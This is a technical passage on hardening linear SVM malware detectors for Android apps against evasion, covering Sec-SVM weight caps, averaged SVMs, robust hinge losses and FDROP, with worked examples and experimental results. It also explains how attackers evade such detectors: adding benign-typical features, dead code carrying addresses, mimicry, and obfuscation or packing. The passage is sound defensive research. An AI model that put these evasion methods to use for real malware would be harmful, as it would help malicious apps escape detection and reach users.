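The argument is sound for separated classes, but a linear SVM may be unable to benefit from it. Suppose apps are described by two blocks of 20 features. Malicious apps contain exactly one of the blocks, and benign apps contain both or neither. Any benign app differs from any malicious app in at least 20 features, so a nearest-class rule withstands nine edits. Yet no linear detector can classify all the apps correctly, even before any edits. The scores of the two kinds of malicious app have the same sum as the scores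 of the two kinds of benign app, so no threshold can separate the malicious scores from the benign ones.

A linear SVM needs the stronger condition that a single straight boundary separates the classes even after every allowed change. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study training under this condition for logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss than the SVM's. They prove that training against attacks leads to the boundary with the widest margin after the worst allowed changes. This boundary generally differs from the ordinary widest-margin boundary.

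One of their data sets has two samples of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). The detector has no bias term, and an attacker can shift each feature by 0.25. Without an attack, weighting the first feature twice as heavily as the second gives the widest margin. Under attack, the second feature of the first sample can fall to zero, and ignoring that feature gives the widest margin. The ordinary and hardened detectors both classify the two training samples correctly. The hardened one loses clean detections only if the feature it ignores would have helped on new samples.

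The proof doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, so it also covers binary features. But a classifier that separates the training apps, which is easy with as many features as Drebin has, may not separate new ones.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) measures overlap directly by matching samples of the two classes that an attacker could make indistinguishable. The share that can be matched determines the lowest error any classifier can have under attack. The method works for any set of changes the attacker can make, including a limited number of edits. If an attacker can only add features, a malicious app can become identical to a benign one only if the benign app already has all of the malicious app's features. A malicious app with even one feature that no benign app has is therefore detectable in principle, although a linear detector may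 still miss it if the attacker adds enough benign features to offset its score.

### What changes with yes-or-no features

The detection formula in the 101-feature example assumes only that scores are roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable when many features contribute and none dominates. The first reduction loses little detection under even weaker assumptions, because almost any smooth measure of performance changes little when the best weights for clean data change slightly. Three other assumptions need more caution.

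The attacker in the example put the entire shift on the strong feature, but an attacker can edit a yes-or-no feature only once. If half the apps in a class have a feature, its standard deviation is 0.5, so one edit shifts it by 2 standard deviations. Three edits make a total shift of 6, but they must fall on three different features. Under that restriction, detection is 94.9% for the uneven detector, 96.3% for the capped one and 92.7% for the equal-weight one. Equal weights are now the worst choice, although they were by far the best when the attacker could shift one feature without limit. In a detector for Android apps, one large weight is a modest weakness, but having many is a serious one.

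The second assumption is that the attacker can change every feature in the direction that helps evasion. If the attacker can only add features, reducing a large positive weight can lose clean detections without making evasion harder.

The third condition is that the features are independent. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a linear classifier's error under attack when its features are correlated and normally distributed. The standard deviation of the score then depends on the correlations as well as the weights. If every pair of weak features in the example had a correlation of 0.1, the equal-weight detector would catch 16% of clean malware at 1% false positives, compared with 97% for the weights that are best on clean data, because the errors of the weak features would no longer average out. Training would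 not have to choose equal weights on such data, because a cap on the weights allows any weight below it.

Correlation between features can also remove the conflict. Suppose the strong feature came in ten identical copies. Replacing its weight of 2 with a weight of 0.2 on each copy would leave every clean score unchanged. If the attacker had to alter each copy separately, detection after a total shift of 6 would rise from 18% to 99.8%. Drebin has some redundancy of this kind, since it records the permissions an app requests, the permissions it uses and the system calls that need them. This redundancy hinders an attacker less if one change to the file alters several of these features at once.

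### Clean gains from less overfitting

All the detectors in the 101-feature example use the true means. A real detector learns its weights from a limited sample, and some of those weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. A penalty or cap that reduces them can improve both clean detection and robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues saw this in neural networks for images. With few training samples, training against attacks raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. The gain shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss. On the full set of digits, clean accuracy was 99.31% with ordinary training, 99.41% with training against a small Euclidean attack and 97.79% with training against one five times as large. On a harder set of colour photographs, training against attacks lowered clean accuracy at every attack size they tried.

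The reason to expect gains is firmer for linear classifiers. Yang and colleagues note that limiting the norm of the weights helps a linear classifier on new samples when a wide margin separates the classes. But the ordinary SVM's penalty already limits this norm, so further hardening can improve clean detection only by removing overfitting that the penalty leaves behind. A comparison with a plain SVM whose C was poorly chosen will therefore overstate the gain.

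An SVM can easily overfit to rare features in Android data. About 96% of the apps in the original Drebin data are benign, so a feature that is unrelated to malware and occurs in three random apps has about an 88% chance of occurring only in benign ones. If it does, and those apps are hard to classify, the SVM can give the feature a weight as low as −3 when C is 1. An attacker can exploit that weight by adding just that feature to a malicious app. The weight doesn't help classify new apps, so capping it loses no real information.

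Forcing the weights to be even, as the infinity-norm penalty does, is riskier because it can amplify accidental correlations in thousands of other features. Averaging several SVMs is another way to reduce the effect of such correlations. In the Android tests by Demontis and colleagues, an averaged SVM beat the plain one on clean data.

More training data also reduces overfitting, but robust detectors need more of it. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) proves a lower bound on the extra error under attack that comes from learning from n samples with d features. When each class is normally distributed, the bound is roughly proportional to e^(−s²/8) · d/n, where s is a signal-to-noise ratio that falls as the attack grows. A drop in s from 6 to 4 raises the bound about twelvefold. The result covers attacks with a limit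 on total change, but because it assumes normally distributed data, it indicates only the direction of the effect for Drebin's features, not its size.

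## Training an SVM with capped feature weights

In the 101-feature example, the best weights against an attacker with a limit on total change were the best clean weights with the largest ones capped. Sec-SVM builds such a cap into SVM training. Demontis and colleagues designed it for Drebin, so they wanted a detector that still computes a simple linear score on a phone and a training method that can handle tens of thousands of apps.

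### From sensitivity to caps

Earlier methods for evening out feature weights were rules of thumb. Demontis and colleagues start instead from the sensitivity of the score, which is how far it falls per unit of change when an attacker turns a malicious sample x into x′:

Δf(x, x′) = (f(x) − f(x′)) / ‖x − x′‖ = w·(x − x′) / ‖x − x′‖

They measure the change in the 1-norm, so for yes-or-no features the denominator is K, the number of edits. Dividing the earlier bound for K edits by K gives

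Δf(x, x′) ≤ (1/K) (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) ≤ |w₍₁₎| = ‖w‖∞

where |w₍₁₎|, |w₍₂₎| and so on are the absolute weights from the largest down. Reducing the largest absolute weight therefore limits the damage per edit for every budget at once, and the developer doesn't need to know K in advance.

Demontis and colleagues scale each detector's absolute weights to sum to 1 so that detectors can be compared. The largest absolute weight is then 1 if a single feature has all the weight and 1/d if all d features count equally. With 10,000 equally weighted features, changing one feature of a sample affects at most a ten-thousandth of the total weight.

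### The objective

Sec-SVM minimises the ordinary SVM objective, ½ w·w plus C times the total hinge loss, subject to

lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

Each weight has a lower cap lₖ and an upper cap uₖ, while the bias has no caps. The training problem remains convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Demontis and colleagues could have penalized ‖w‖∞ instead, with much the same effect, but they chose caps because these can differ from feature to feature.

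Because Sec-SVM keeps the term ½ w·w, it does not force all weights to be equal. Loose caps affect only the strongest features, as in the capped detector of the 101-feature example. As the caps tighten, more weights reach them, until the solution resembles that of the infinity-norm SVM.

Capping weights during training is different from training an ordinary SVM and cutting its weights down afterwards. Suppose there are four training apps. Two are malicious and share one feature, and each also has a second feature of its own. The other two are benign and have none of these features. With C = 1, the solutions are:

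| | Plain SVM | Plain SVM, weights cut to 1 afterwards | SVM trained with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the shared feature | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each other feature | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Bias | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score of each malicious app | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Score without the shared feature | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

Cutting the shared feature's weight after training lowers the malicious apps' scores, and an attacker can still evade the detector by removing that feature. Training with the cap raises the other weights to compensate, so the malicious apps still score 1. After the attack they score exactly 0, the lowest score the detector flags.

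An SVM's weights are a sum over the training apps, each multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ. Sec-SVM's weights are the same kind of sum, cut off at the caps, but with different values of αᵢ. Apps that lose score because of a cap get a larger αᵢ, which raises the weights of their other features. If those features are already at their caps, or the app has no others, the loss remains and detection may suffer even without an attack.

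### The training algorithm

Demontis and colleagues train Sec-SVM with projected stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the training objective. Each step uses a random sample of the data, and the algorithm then moves any weight outside the allowed range back into it. The hinge loss has a kink where it reaches zero, so the algorithm uses subgradients, which generalize gradients to functions with kinks.

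1. Choose random starting weights within the caps and a random bias, and compute the objective.
2. Draw a random subset of the training apps and pick out those with yᵢ f(xᵢ) < 1, the ones that still have a loss.
3. Compute the subgradients over those apps: ∇w = w − C Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ for the weights and ∇b = −C Σᵢ yᵢ for the bias.
4. Set the step size η = γ η₀ s(t), where η₀ is the initial step, s(t) shrinks with the iteration number t, and γ comes from trying several values.
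5. Replace w with w − η∇w.
6. Set every weight above its upper cap to that cap, and every weight below its lower cap to that one.
7. Replace b with b − η∇b.
8. Compute the objective again. Stop if it has changed by less than a small constant ε, and otherwise go back to step 2.

A malicious app that scores too low raises the weights of all its features, and a benign app that scores too high lowers them. Once a feature's weight reaches its cap, step 6 cancels any further change beyond it. The app's loss persists, so the weights of its uncapped features keep changing. Step 6 adds little computation because it needs only one or two comparisons per feature.

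Demontis and colleagues set η₀ to 0.5 for Drebin, varied γ from 10 to 70 in increments of 10, and used s(t) = 2^(−0.01t)/√n for n training apps, so the step size halves every 100 iterations. In *CClassifierSecSVM*, which Biggio and Melis wrote for the SecML library, γ is an exponent rather than a multiplier. The code is meant to search for a good step size by making each trial step about a thousand times smaller than the last, but two bugs prevent this. The stopping tolerance overwrites the step parameter, which makes every trial after the first negligible, and the program never undoes a step that made the objective worse. In effect, it takes one step per iteration, on a sample as large as the whole training set, and relies on the shrinking step size to converge.

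Details like these can affect how much accuracy the defence appears to lose. Pierazzi and colleagues built their own Sec-SVM as a single-layer neural network and clipped its weights at every training step. It did worse than the plain SVM on clean data. They attributed this partly to the defence and partly to their network converging slightly less well than the standard solver that trained the plain SVM. Comparing a capped SVM from one program with a plain SVM from another therefore mixes the effect of the caps with the effect of the optimiser. A developer can separate the two by training a third detector with the capped program and infinite caps, which are the default in SecML.

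### Different caps for different features

Attackers remove features with positive weights and add features with negative ones, so the upper cap on a feature's weight should depend on how easy the feature is to remove, and the lower cap on how easy it is to add. A permission in the manifest is easy to add but hard to remove, so a large positive weight on it is fairly safe, while a large negative weight makes evasion easier. A network address in the code is easy to add and fairly easy to hide by encrypting the string, so both of its caps should be tight.

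Demontis and colleagues suggest giving larger weights to features that are hard to manipulate, if a developer can identify them. They doubt that this is easy and consider it more practical to treat all features equally. Their experiment used one upper and one lower cap for all features. Biggio and Melis's code can also apply each cap to a chosen list of features and leave the rest uncapped.

Separate caps have been tested more fully against a different problem, the gradual change in apps over the years. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, trained Drebin's SVM on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. For each feature, they multiplied the SVM's weight by the slope of the feature's monthly frequency in malware. A large negative product means the feature lowers malware scores over time. For example, the address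 www.google.com had a weight of −0.44 and was becoming more common in malicious apps, while a signal that the user has unlocked the phone had a weight of 0.80 and was disappearing from them.

About 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decline in detection. Angioni and colleagues capped the absolute weights of only those features, at either 0.8 or 0.2, in a detector called SVM-CB (for "custom bounds"). The plain SVM detected 76.4% of malware at the start of the test period but only 28.8% in month 16. With the limit of 0.2, detection started below 70%, then mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, and ended at 35.8%. With the limit of 0.8, it fell from 69.4% to 43.2%. At low false positive rates, the capped detectors overtook the plain one after about ten months.

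The result is encouraging for selective caps, but the caps may not fully explain it. Of the 20 unstable features whose weights Angioni and colleagues list, only two exceeded 0.8 in the plain SVM. A limit of 0.8 should have changed little, yet initial detection fell by seven percentage points. SVM-CB also drops the ½ w·w term and trains for a fixed number of gradient steps. Either change could explain part of both the initial drop in detection and its later steadiness.

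### The 2017 experiment

Demontis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from the Drebin data. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of them and gave the other half to the simulated attackers who had no access to the detectors' training data. The remaining 66,944 apps served as the test set.

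Drebin extracted more than a million features from these apps. To save computation, the researchers kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malware and benign apps, 3,010 from the manifest and 6,990 from the code. This reduced plain Drebin's accuracy only slightly. But very rare features cannot differ much in frequency between the two groups, so the selection probably removed many of the accidental weights that make an ordinary SVM easy to evade. Capping the weights may therefore have a larger effect on the full feature set.

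All the detectors used C = 1. Five-fold cross-validation selected Sec-SVM's upper cap from 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and its lower cap from −0.1, −0.5 and −1, using a rule that combined detection performance with and without a simulated attack. This grid was coarse. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) used the same apps in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* and typically chose a cap of 0.25, which was not in the 2017 grid. They also chose C = 0.1 for the plain SVM, so the plain SVM of 2017 may have been easier to evade than a more strongly regularised one.

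The experiment included a third detector, MCS-SVM (multiple classifier system SVM), which combines 50 ordinary SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features. Averaging their weights and biases gives a single linear detector that scores apps as quickly as any other linear detector.

MCS-SVM detected the most unaltered malware, over 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. The plain SVM came next, and Sec-SVM was slightly worse. The ranking was the same when the researchers replaced the test malware with about 1,500 samples from two other collections, together called Contagio, although some of them are also in the Drebin data.

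An attacker with full knowledge needed two changes to bring the plain SVM down to 60% detection and fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. MCS-SVM was also weaker than Sec-SVM under this attack. Sec-SVM still had a clear lead when the attacker had to work from a substitute model.

The weights of the three detectors differ in size and in what they encourage an attacker to do.

| | Largest absolute weight | Feature the attack changed most often | Type of change | That feature's share of total absolute weight |
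|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | about 2.5 | Call that reads the text of an SMS | Added | 0.25% |
| MCS-SVM | about 1 | Permission to use stored account credentials | Added | 0.13% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | Call that identifies the mobile network | Removed | 0.04% |

The shares in the last column do not depend on the scale of the weights. The share of the most-changed feature is about one-sixth as large in Sec-SVM as in the plain SVM, so the caps made the weights more even, not just smaller.

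The five features that the attack changed most often were all removed from the app when the target was Sec-SVM, but added when it was the plain SVM. Demontis and colleagues attribute this difference to cross-validation, which chose a larger cap for positive weights than for negative ones. Since the largest weight was 0.5 and the grid had three values, the usual caps were probably 0.5 for positive weights and −0.1 for negative ones. In that case, adding a feature lowers Sec-SVM's score by at most 0.1, compared with up to 2.5 for the plain SVM. To lower the score faster, the attacker has to remove working code, such as the call that identifies the mobile network, which 46% of the malicious apps contain.

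This may also explain why the number of changes rose more than fivefold when the largest weight fell about fivefold, from 2.5 to 0.5. Many malicious apps have only a few heavily weighted features that the attacker can remove from the code. After removing those, the attacker has to rely on additions, which achieve much less.

### What averaging shows about the cost

MCS-SVM caught more unaltered malware than the plain SVM, and its smaller weights made it harder to evade. So a linear detector could do better than the plain SVM with the same features, and part of the plain SVM's weakness could be avoided without catching less unaltered malware.

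Averaging reduces large weights in two ways. Each feature is available to only about half of the 50 SVMs and has a weight of zero in the others, so a feature that gets a weight of 2.5 when available averages about 1.25. An SVM that lacks a strong feature also has to rely on related ones. For example, if the permission to send SMS is missing, the system call that sends them can receive much of its weight. Averaging also cancels some of the chance patterns that each SVM learns from its particular set of training apps, which most likely explains the gain in clean detection. However, the method requires training 50 SVMs instead of one.

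Sec-SVM reduced the largest weight further than averaging could, to half that of MCS-SVM, but at this point clean detection fell. Demontis and colleagues did not try the two methods together. Combining them would be simple, because the average of 50 weights within a cap is also within that cap. Their data do not show whether the combination would keep both the gain in clean detection from averaging and the robustness from the caps.

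Demontis and colleagues hold that designing a detector for security "does not necessarily require one to trade classification accuracy", but they also state that Sec-SVM is slightly worse at detecting unaltered malware. MCS-SVM supports the general claim, since it was more robust than the plain SVM with no loss of clean detection. Sec-SVM did trade some clean detection for robustness. Its loss was small compared with the plain SVM and larger compared with MCS-SVM, which is the fairer baseline for a developer who could have used either. A loss that small may well be worth accepting for the gain in robustness.

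Demontis and colleagues say that Sec-SVM may not perform satisfactorily against well-informed attackers. They recommend frequent retraining and varied training data to keep attackers from learning enough about the detector to evade it.

### Obfuscation and the manifest-only detector

A less informed attacker may run malware through a tool that disguises code. The researchers tested this with DexGuard, a commercial product that legitimate app developers use to protect their code from copying. They applied four transformations and three combinations of them to the Contagio malware, which gave about 10,500 disguised samples.

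Most of the transformations change Drebin's features very little. Renaming an app's own classes and methods has little effect because the features mainly record calls to the Android system, whose names cannot change. Reflection, which makes calls indirectly, hides how the parts of the code connect but not the names of the system functions. Encrypting text strings hides network addresses. Encrypting whole classes was the most effective single transformation because it hides many system calls, but it leaves the manifest intact.

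Sec-SVM and MCS-SVM performed about equally well on the disguised malware, and both typically detected more of it than the plain SVM. Spreading weight across many features therefore also helps when a tool deletes some of them without targeting the detector. The gap was modest, since every detector still caught at least 90% of the malware. But DexGuard only partly disguises an app, and Demontis and colleagues left out packers, which load all of an app's code while it runs and can defeat this kind of analysis altogether.

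The researchers also trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone. Attackers can hardly remove incriminating entries from the manifest, which should make malware harder to disguise as a benign app. Like the others, this version had 10,000 features, 8,904 of them names of app components.

However, the manifest-only detector was significantly worse on unaltered malware, and it also did worse than Sec-SVM on the disguised samples. DexGuard damages the code features and barely touches the manifest, so the code features were still useful for detection even when damaged. Using only manifest features also protects against only one kind of edit, because an attacker can add as many permissions and components to the manifest as before. Capping the weight of a feature that an attacker can manipulate keeps some of the detection value that would be lost by deleting it.

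### The limit set by the features

Caps work by making each edit less effective, so an attacker who can make enough edits will still succeed. The mimicry attack in the 2017 experiment shows where this leads. The attacker knows which features Drebin uses and has a separate collection of apps, but knows nothing about the learning algorithm. In place of the detector's weights, the attacker uses a simple estimate for each feature:

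ŵₖ = (share of malicious apps with feature k) − (share of benign apps with feature k)

The attacker first changes the features for which this difference is largest in absolute value, adding those typical of benign apps and removing those typical of malware. A feature found in 30% of benign apps and 5% of malicious ones has an estimate of −0.25, so the attacker would add it before one with an estimate of −0.1.

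Mimicry needs more changes than a full-knowledge attack, which is based on the detector's real weights, because it changes some features to which the detector gives little weight. But its changes are useful against any detector. After many of them, feature frequencies in the altered malware came very close to those in benign apps, even though the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest. The full-knowledge attack left the malware less like benign apps because it targeted only one detector's weights.

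Once malicious and benign apps have nearly the same feature vectors, as in the four-feature example, no choice of weights and no nonlinear detector can separate them. Demontis and colleagues conclude that this vulnerability lies in the features and not in the learning algorithm, and that developers need features that are harder to manipulate.

One such improvement is to extract features only from methods the app can actually reach. To add a network address to an app, an attacker can write a method that contains the address and never call it. Drebin records the address as a feature, although the app behaves exactly as before. If the detector ignored unreachable methods, the attacker would have to insert the address or system call into working code without disturbing the values that code uses. The detector's weights would stay the same, but each edit would require more effort from the attacker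 and carry more risk.

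## Training an SVM against bounded shifts of every sample

Weight caps limit how far one edit can lower any sample's score. A second family of defences gives each training sample a region containing every altered version an attacker might produce, and training aims to put the whole region on the correct side of the boundary. This is closer to real evasion than the budget of Xu and colleagues, which all the samples share.

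### The robust hinge loss

Suppose an attacker can shift sample i by any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρᵢ. The most harmful shift lowers yᵢ f(xᵢ) by ρᵢ‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. The hinge loss never falls as yᵢ f(xᵢ) gets smaller, so the same shift also produces the largest loss:

max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ρᵢ‖w‖*)

Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, derive this loss for Euclidean shifts, where the dual norm is the ordinary length ‖w‖. Their robust SVM minimises

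½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ρᵢ‖w‖)

This is the ordinary SVM when every radius ρᵢ is zero. A developer who expects attacks only on malicious samples can set ρᵢ to zero for the benign ones.

The norm now appears inside each hinge, whereas the shared budget adds a single penalty c‖w‖ outside the sum. If ‖w‖ is 2 and ρ is 0.5, a malicious sample must score at least 2, instead of 1, to avoid a loss. One that scores 3 adds nothing to the objective, and one that scores 1.5 adds 0.5. The shared penalty depends only on c and ‖w‖, so it is the same whatever the samples score.

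If all m samples incur a loss and have the same radius, the norm terms add up to C·mρ‖w‖, which grows with m, as Xu and colleagues feared. They cite earlier experiments in which an SVM with a plain norm penalty often outperformed one that gave each sample its own uncertainty region. But the disturbance in those experiments was neutral noise, which rarely pushes every sample in its worst direction at once. An evader with access to the detector can push every sample that way, so the objection is weaker for malware.

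### Which margin gets smaller

Nguyen and colleagues note that the robust SVM typically has a smaller margin than the standard one. This is not in itself a defect, because the robust SVM's margin is measured from the boundary to the edge of the nearest region rather than to the nearest sample, as in the standard SVM.

Suppose the classes are separable, the nearest samples lie 2 units from the widest-margin boundary, and every sample can shift by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. If training allows no errors, the robust SVM learns the same boundary. The nearest samples are still 2 units away, but the robust margin is 1.5 because those samples can shift 0.5 toward the boundary.

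The ordinary margin can actually shrink when the radii differ or the attack uses another norm. In the two-sample example from Feng and Paudice, the robust boundary is 0.50 from the nearest sample, while the ordinary boundary is 0.56 away. But the robust boundary is farther from the nearest region, at 0.25 instead of 0.22.

When every sample has the same Euclidean radius ρ, the robust SVM draws the same boundary as an ordinary SVM with a smaller C, even if the classes overlap. If the robust SVM's weights have length t, each sample must score at least 1 + ρt on its own side to avoid any loss. Dividing w and b by 1 + ρt reduces this required score to 1 without moving the boundary. The rescaled weights have the lowest total hinge loss possible for their length, so an ordinary SVM finds the same solution at some value of C. Comparing the optimality conditions of the two problems shows that this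 value is smaller than the robust SVM's C.

If only the malicious samples have regions, all of the same radius ρ, the weights are again those of an ordinary SVM with a smaller C, but the boundary moves ρ/2 closer to the benign samples. This raises both detection and false alarms, and a developer who sets the threshold for a fixed false positive rate cancels the move. Separate regions are therefore worth the extra complexity only if they differ in size or if their shape does not match the Euclidean penalty.

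### What happens as the regions grow

If a robust SVM with C = 1 trains on a single feature, with one malicious sample at +2 and one benign sample at −2, it gives the feature a weight of 1/(2 − ρ) or 2(2 − ρ), whichever is smaller.

| Radius ρ | Weight | Worst-case loss per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

As ρ increases, the weight first grows, so that even the edges of the regions score 1 on their own side. As the gap between the regions closes, the penalty on the weight needed for this exceeds the loss it would prevent, so the optimal SVM has a smaller weight and some loss. At ρ = 2 the regions touch and the feature's weight is zero.

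In a large training set, a few overlapping regions only add some loss. The weights collapse to zero at larger radii, as Nguyen and colleagues' optimality conditions show. The robust weight vector points in the same direction as the sum Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, but it is shorter by Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ. If the length of the sum is at most Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ, every weight is zero. With equal radii ρ and equally many samples in each class, this happens once ρ reaches half the distance between the class means.

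Once all the weights are zero, the output depends only on the bias, so every sample gets the same label. If the classes differ in size, that label is the more common class. On the original Drebin data, such a detector would label every app benign and classify about 96% of them correctly.

### Deleted features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, use regions that are not balls. Their method, FDROP, assumes that an attacker can delete up to K features from each sample by setting them to zero. The robust loss is

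max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the sum of the K largest values of yᵢ wⱼ xᵢⱼ, the features that contribute most to the correct answer. If K is 1 and a malicious sample owes its score to a single weight of 3, then s is 3. If it owes the same score to three weights of 1, s is only 1. A weight cap applies to a feature everywhere, but FDROP penalises a large weight only through samples that would be in trouble without it.

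Attackers on Android mostly add features, which FDROP does not model directly. It gives some indirect protection because it also deletes features from benign samples. A benign app that depends on one strongly negative weight has a high worst-case loss, so training tends to spread that weight over several features. Adding any one of those features then helps an attacker less. A more direct defence would define s for malicious apps as the total size of the K most negative weights among the features they lack. The same optimisation method could handle this.

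Globerson and Roweis tested FDROP on two sets of spam data. The public SpamBase collection has 4,601 emails described by 57 features, and the other set has 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, described by 185 terms. They trained on only 50 emails at a time. On SpamBase, FDROP made fewer errors than the ordinary SVM even when no features had been deleted, which they attribute to overfitting by the SVM or to changes in the spam over time. On the mailbox data, FDROP was better for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, the error rates of both methods approached that of always predicting the more common class.

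The gain on clean data is encouraging, but an SVM trained on 50 emails has far more overfitting to remove than one trained on tens of thousands of apps. The tests also favoured FDROP because Globerson and Roweis tuned K to the strength of the damage, choosing it on 200 separate samples with the same number of deletions as the test set. In their tests on handwritten digits, the deletions were random and the best K was well below the number of deleted pixels (for example, about 25 when 50 pixels were missing from images of 4s and 7s). A deliberate attacker would do more damage with the same number of deletions.

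They also considered an attacker who must delete the same K features from every sample. This suits a word that disappears from all spam, and it is less pessimistic than letting the attacker delete different features from each sample. However, they found no more efficient way to train against this attacker than trying every set of K features. There are about 43 billion ways to choose ten of SpamBase's 57 features.

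### Free-range and restrained attacks

In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) let only the malicious samples move and compare two kinds of region they can move within. In the free-range model, each feature can move up to a fraction C_f of the way to its lowest or highest possible value. All features can move at once, so the model is closer to a limit on the change per feature than to a limit on the number of edits. At C_f = 1, a malicious sample can take any possible feature values, including those of a benign sample.

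The restrained model moves each feature toward a target, which in the reported experiments is the average benign sample. A feature with value x and target t can cover at most this share of the gap:

Cξ (1 − Cδ |t − x| / (|x| + |t|))

Both constants lie between 0 and 1, and the assumed attack gets stronger as Cξ rises or Cδ falls. The fraction restricts large relative changes, on the assumption that they would make the sample lose some of its malicious function. This causes a problem for malware because, when a sample lacks a feature, x is zero and the fraction is 1, so setting Cδ = 1 rules out adding any missing feature.

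To test the detectors, Zhou and colleagues moved each malicious sample part of the way toward a randomly chosen benign one. They trained on about 230 emails from SpamBase and 3,500 pages from a web-spam collection with 254 features. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on unaltered data and after the malicious samples were moved half the distance. The ordinary SVM's accuracy is given as a range because it was run once alongside each robust model.

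| SVM | Email, clean | Email, attacked | Web, clean | Web, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.1–88.4 | 74.2–76.1 | 87.1–87.4 | 64.4–65.9 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 68.4 | 61.7 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained, moderate | 87.4 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 77.2 |
| Restrained, strong | 83.6 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 74.9 |

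The moderate setting is Cδ = 0.5 for email and Cξ = 0.5 for web spam, with the other constant at 1. The strong setting is Cδ = 0.1 and Cξ = 0.9.

The moderate restrained SVM lost 1.0 point of clean accuracy on email and 1.6 on web spam, and gained about 9 and 11 points under attack. The strong setting was less accurate than the moderate one on clean data and against this attack. It did better only when the malicious samples moved 70% of the way. Only the mild settings, with Cξ at 0.1 or 0.3, lost nothing on clean web spam, although Zhou and colleagues write this of the restrained SVM in general.

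On web spam, the free-range SVM with C_f of 0.7 or higher had an accuracy of 60.6% at every attack strength, even when the altered spam was an exact copy of benign pages. It was almost certainly flagging every page as spam. Detectors that let nearly all the altered spam through scored about 40%, so benign pages must make up about 40% of the test set. Flagging every page would therefore give an accuracy of about 60%, despite a false positive rate of 100%.

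Zhou and colleagues also created two artificial data sets, which show that the loss of clean accuracy depends on how much the classes overlap. With well-separated classes, the free-range SVM at C_f = 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 99.6%, which fell to 93.0% when malicious samples moved 70% of the way to benign ones. The ordinary SVM fell from 100% to 50.2%. With overlapping classes, even a milder C_f of 0.3 cut clean accuracy from 93.2% to 85.9%, but it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 80.7% when malicious samples moved halfway to benign ones. The restrained SVM hardly differed from the ordinary one on those data.

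The simulated attacker copied benign samples without using the detector's weights, much like the mimicry attack on Drebin. An attacker who knew the weights could do more damage with changes of the same size, so these accuracies under attack are not worst cases.

### Training time

Globerson and Roweis turn the search for the worst deletions into extra variables in the training problem, roughly one for each feature of each sample. They consider this feasible for about a thousand samples and a thousand features. The 2017 Android experiment, with 30,000 training apps and 10,000 features, would need about 300 million extra variables. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) gives two methods for a similar problem. The first is an approximation that linear programming can solve, and the second learns from one sample at a time.

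For a linear detector, a program can also compute each sample's worst change directly from the current weights and then take an ordinary gradient step. This avoids the extra variables, but convergence may be slow. Feng and Paudice study gradient descent with a constant step size on a logistic loss, against an attacker who can shift every feature. They prove that for any number of steps, there is a data set on which the loss is still a fixed amount above its minimum. A developer who stops training too early could blame robustness for errors caused by poor convergence.

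Nguyen and colleagues save time by discarding samples that cannot affect the result. During training, their program computes an upper and a lower bound on the best value of the objective. If the bounds differ by G, the best weights lie within √(2G) of the current ones. If a sample's whole region stays beyond the margin for all weights within that distance, the program can drop the sample.

The rules made training 1.07 to 18.96 times faster on a set of 569 breast-cancer samples and 1.54 to 9.85 times faster on SpamBase, depending on C and ρ. They don't change the final boundary, so the speed-up doesn't affect clean detection or robustness.

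The experiments used a general-purpose solver as the baseline and a single Euclidean radius for all samples in each run. By the rescaling argument above, an ordinary SVM with a smaller C has the same boundary, and fast programs for ordinary SVMs already exist. The screening rules are more useful when the radii differ between samples, which the theory covers but the experiments do not.

### Kernels and bounds in the transformed space

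A kernel SVM scores a sample by its similarity to the training samples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

The kernel k measures the similarity between two samples, and the score is linear in the transformed sample φ(x). Papers on kernels call the space of φ(x) the feature space, which is different from the list of features an attacker edits. A nonlinear boundary alone is not a defence, since Biggio and colleagues evaded SVMs with both linear and nonlinear kernels.

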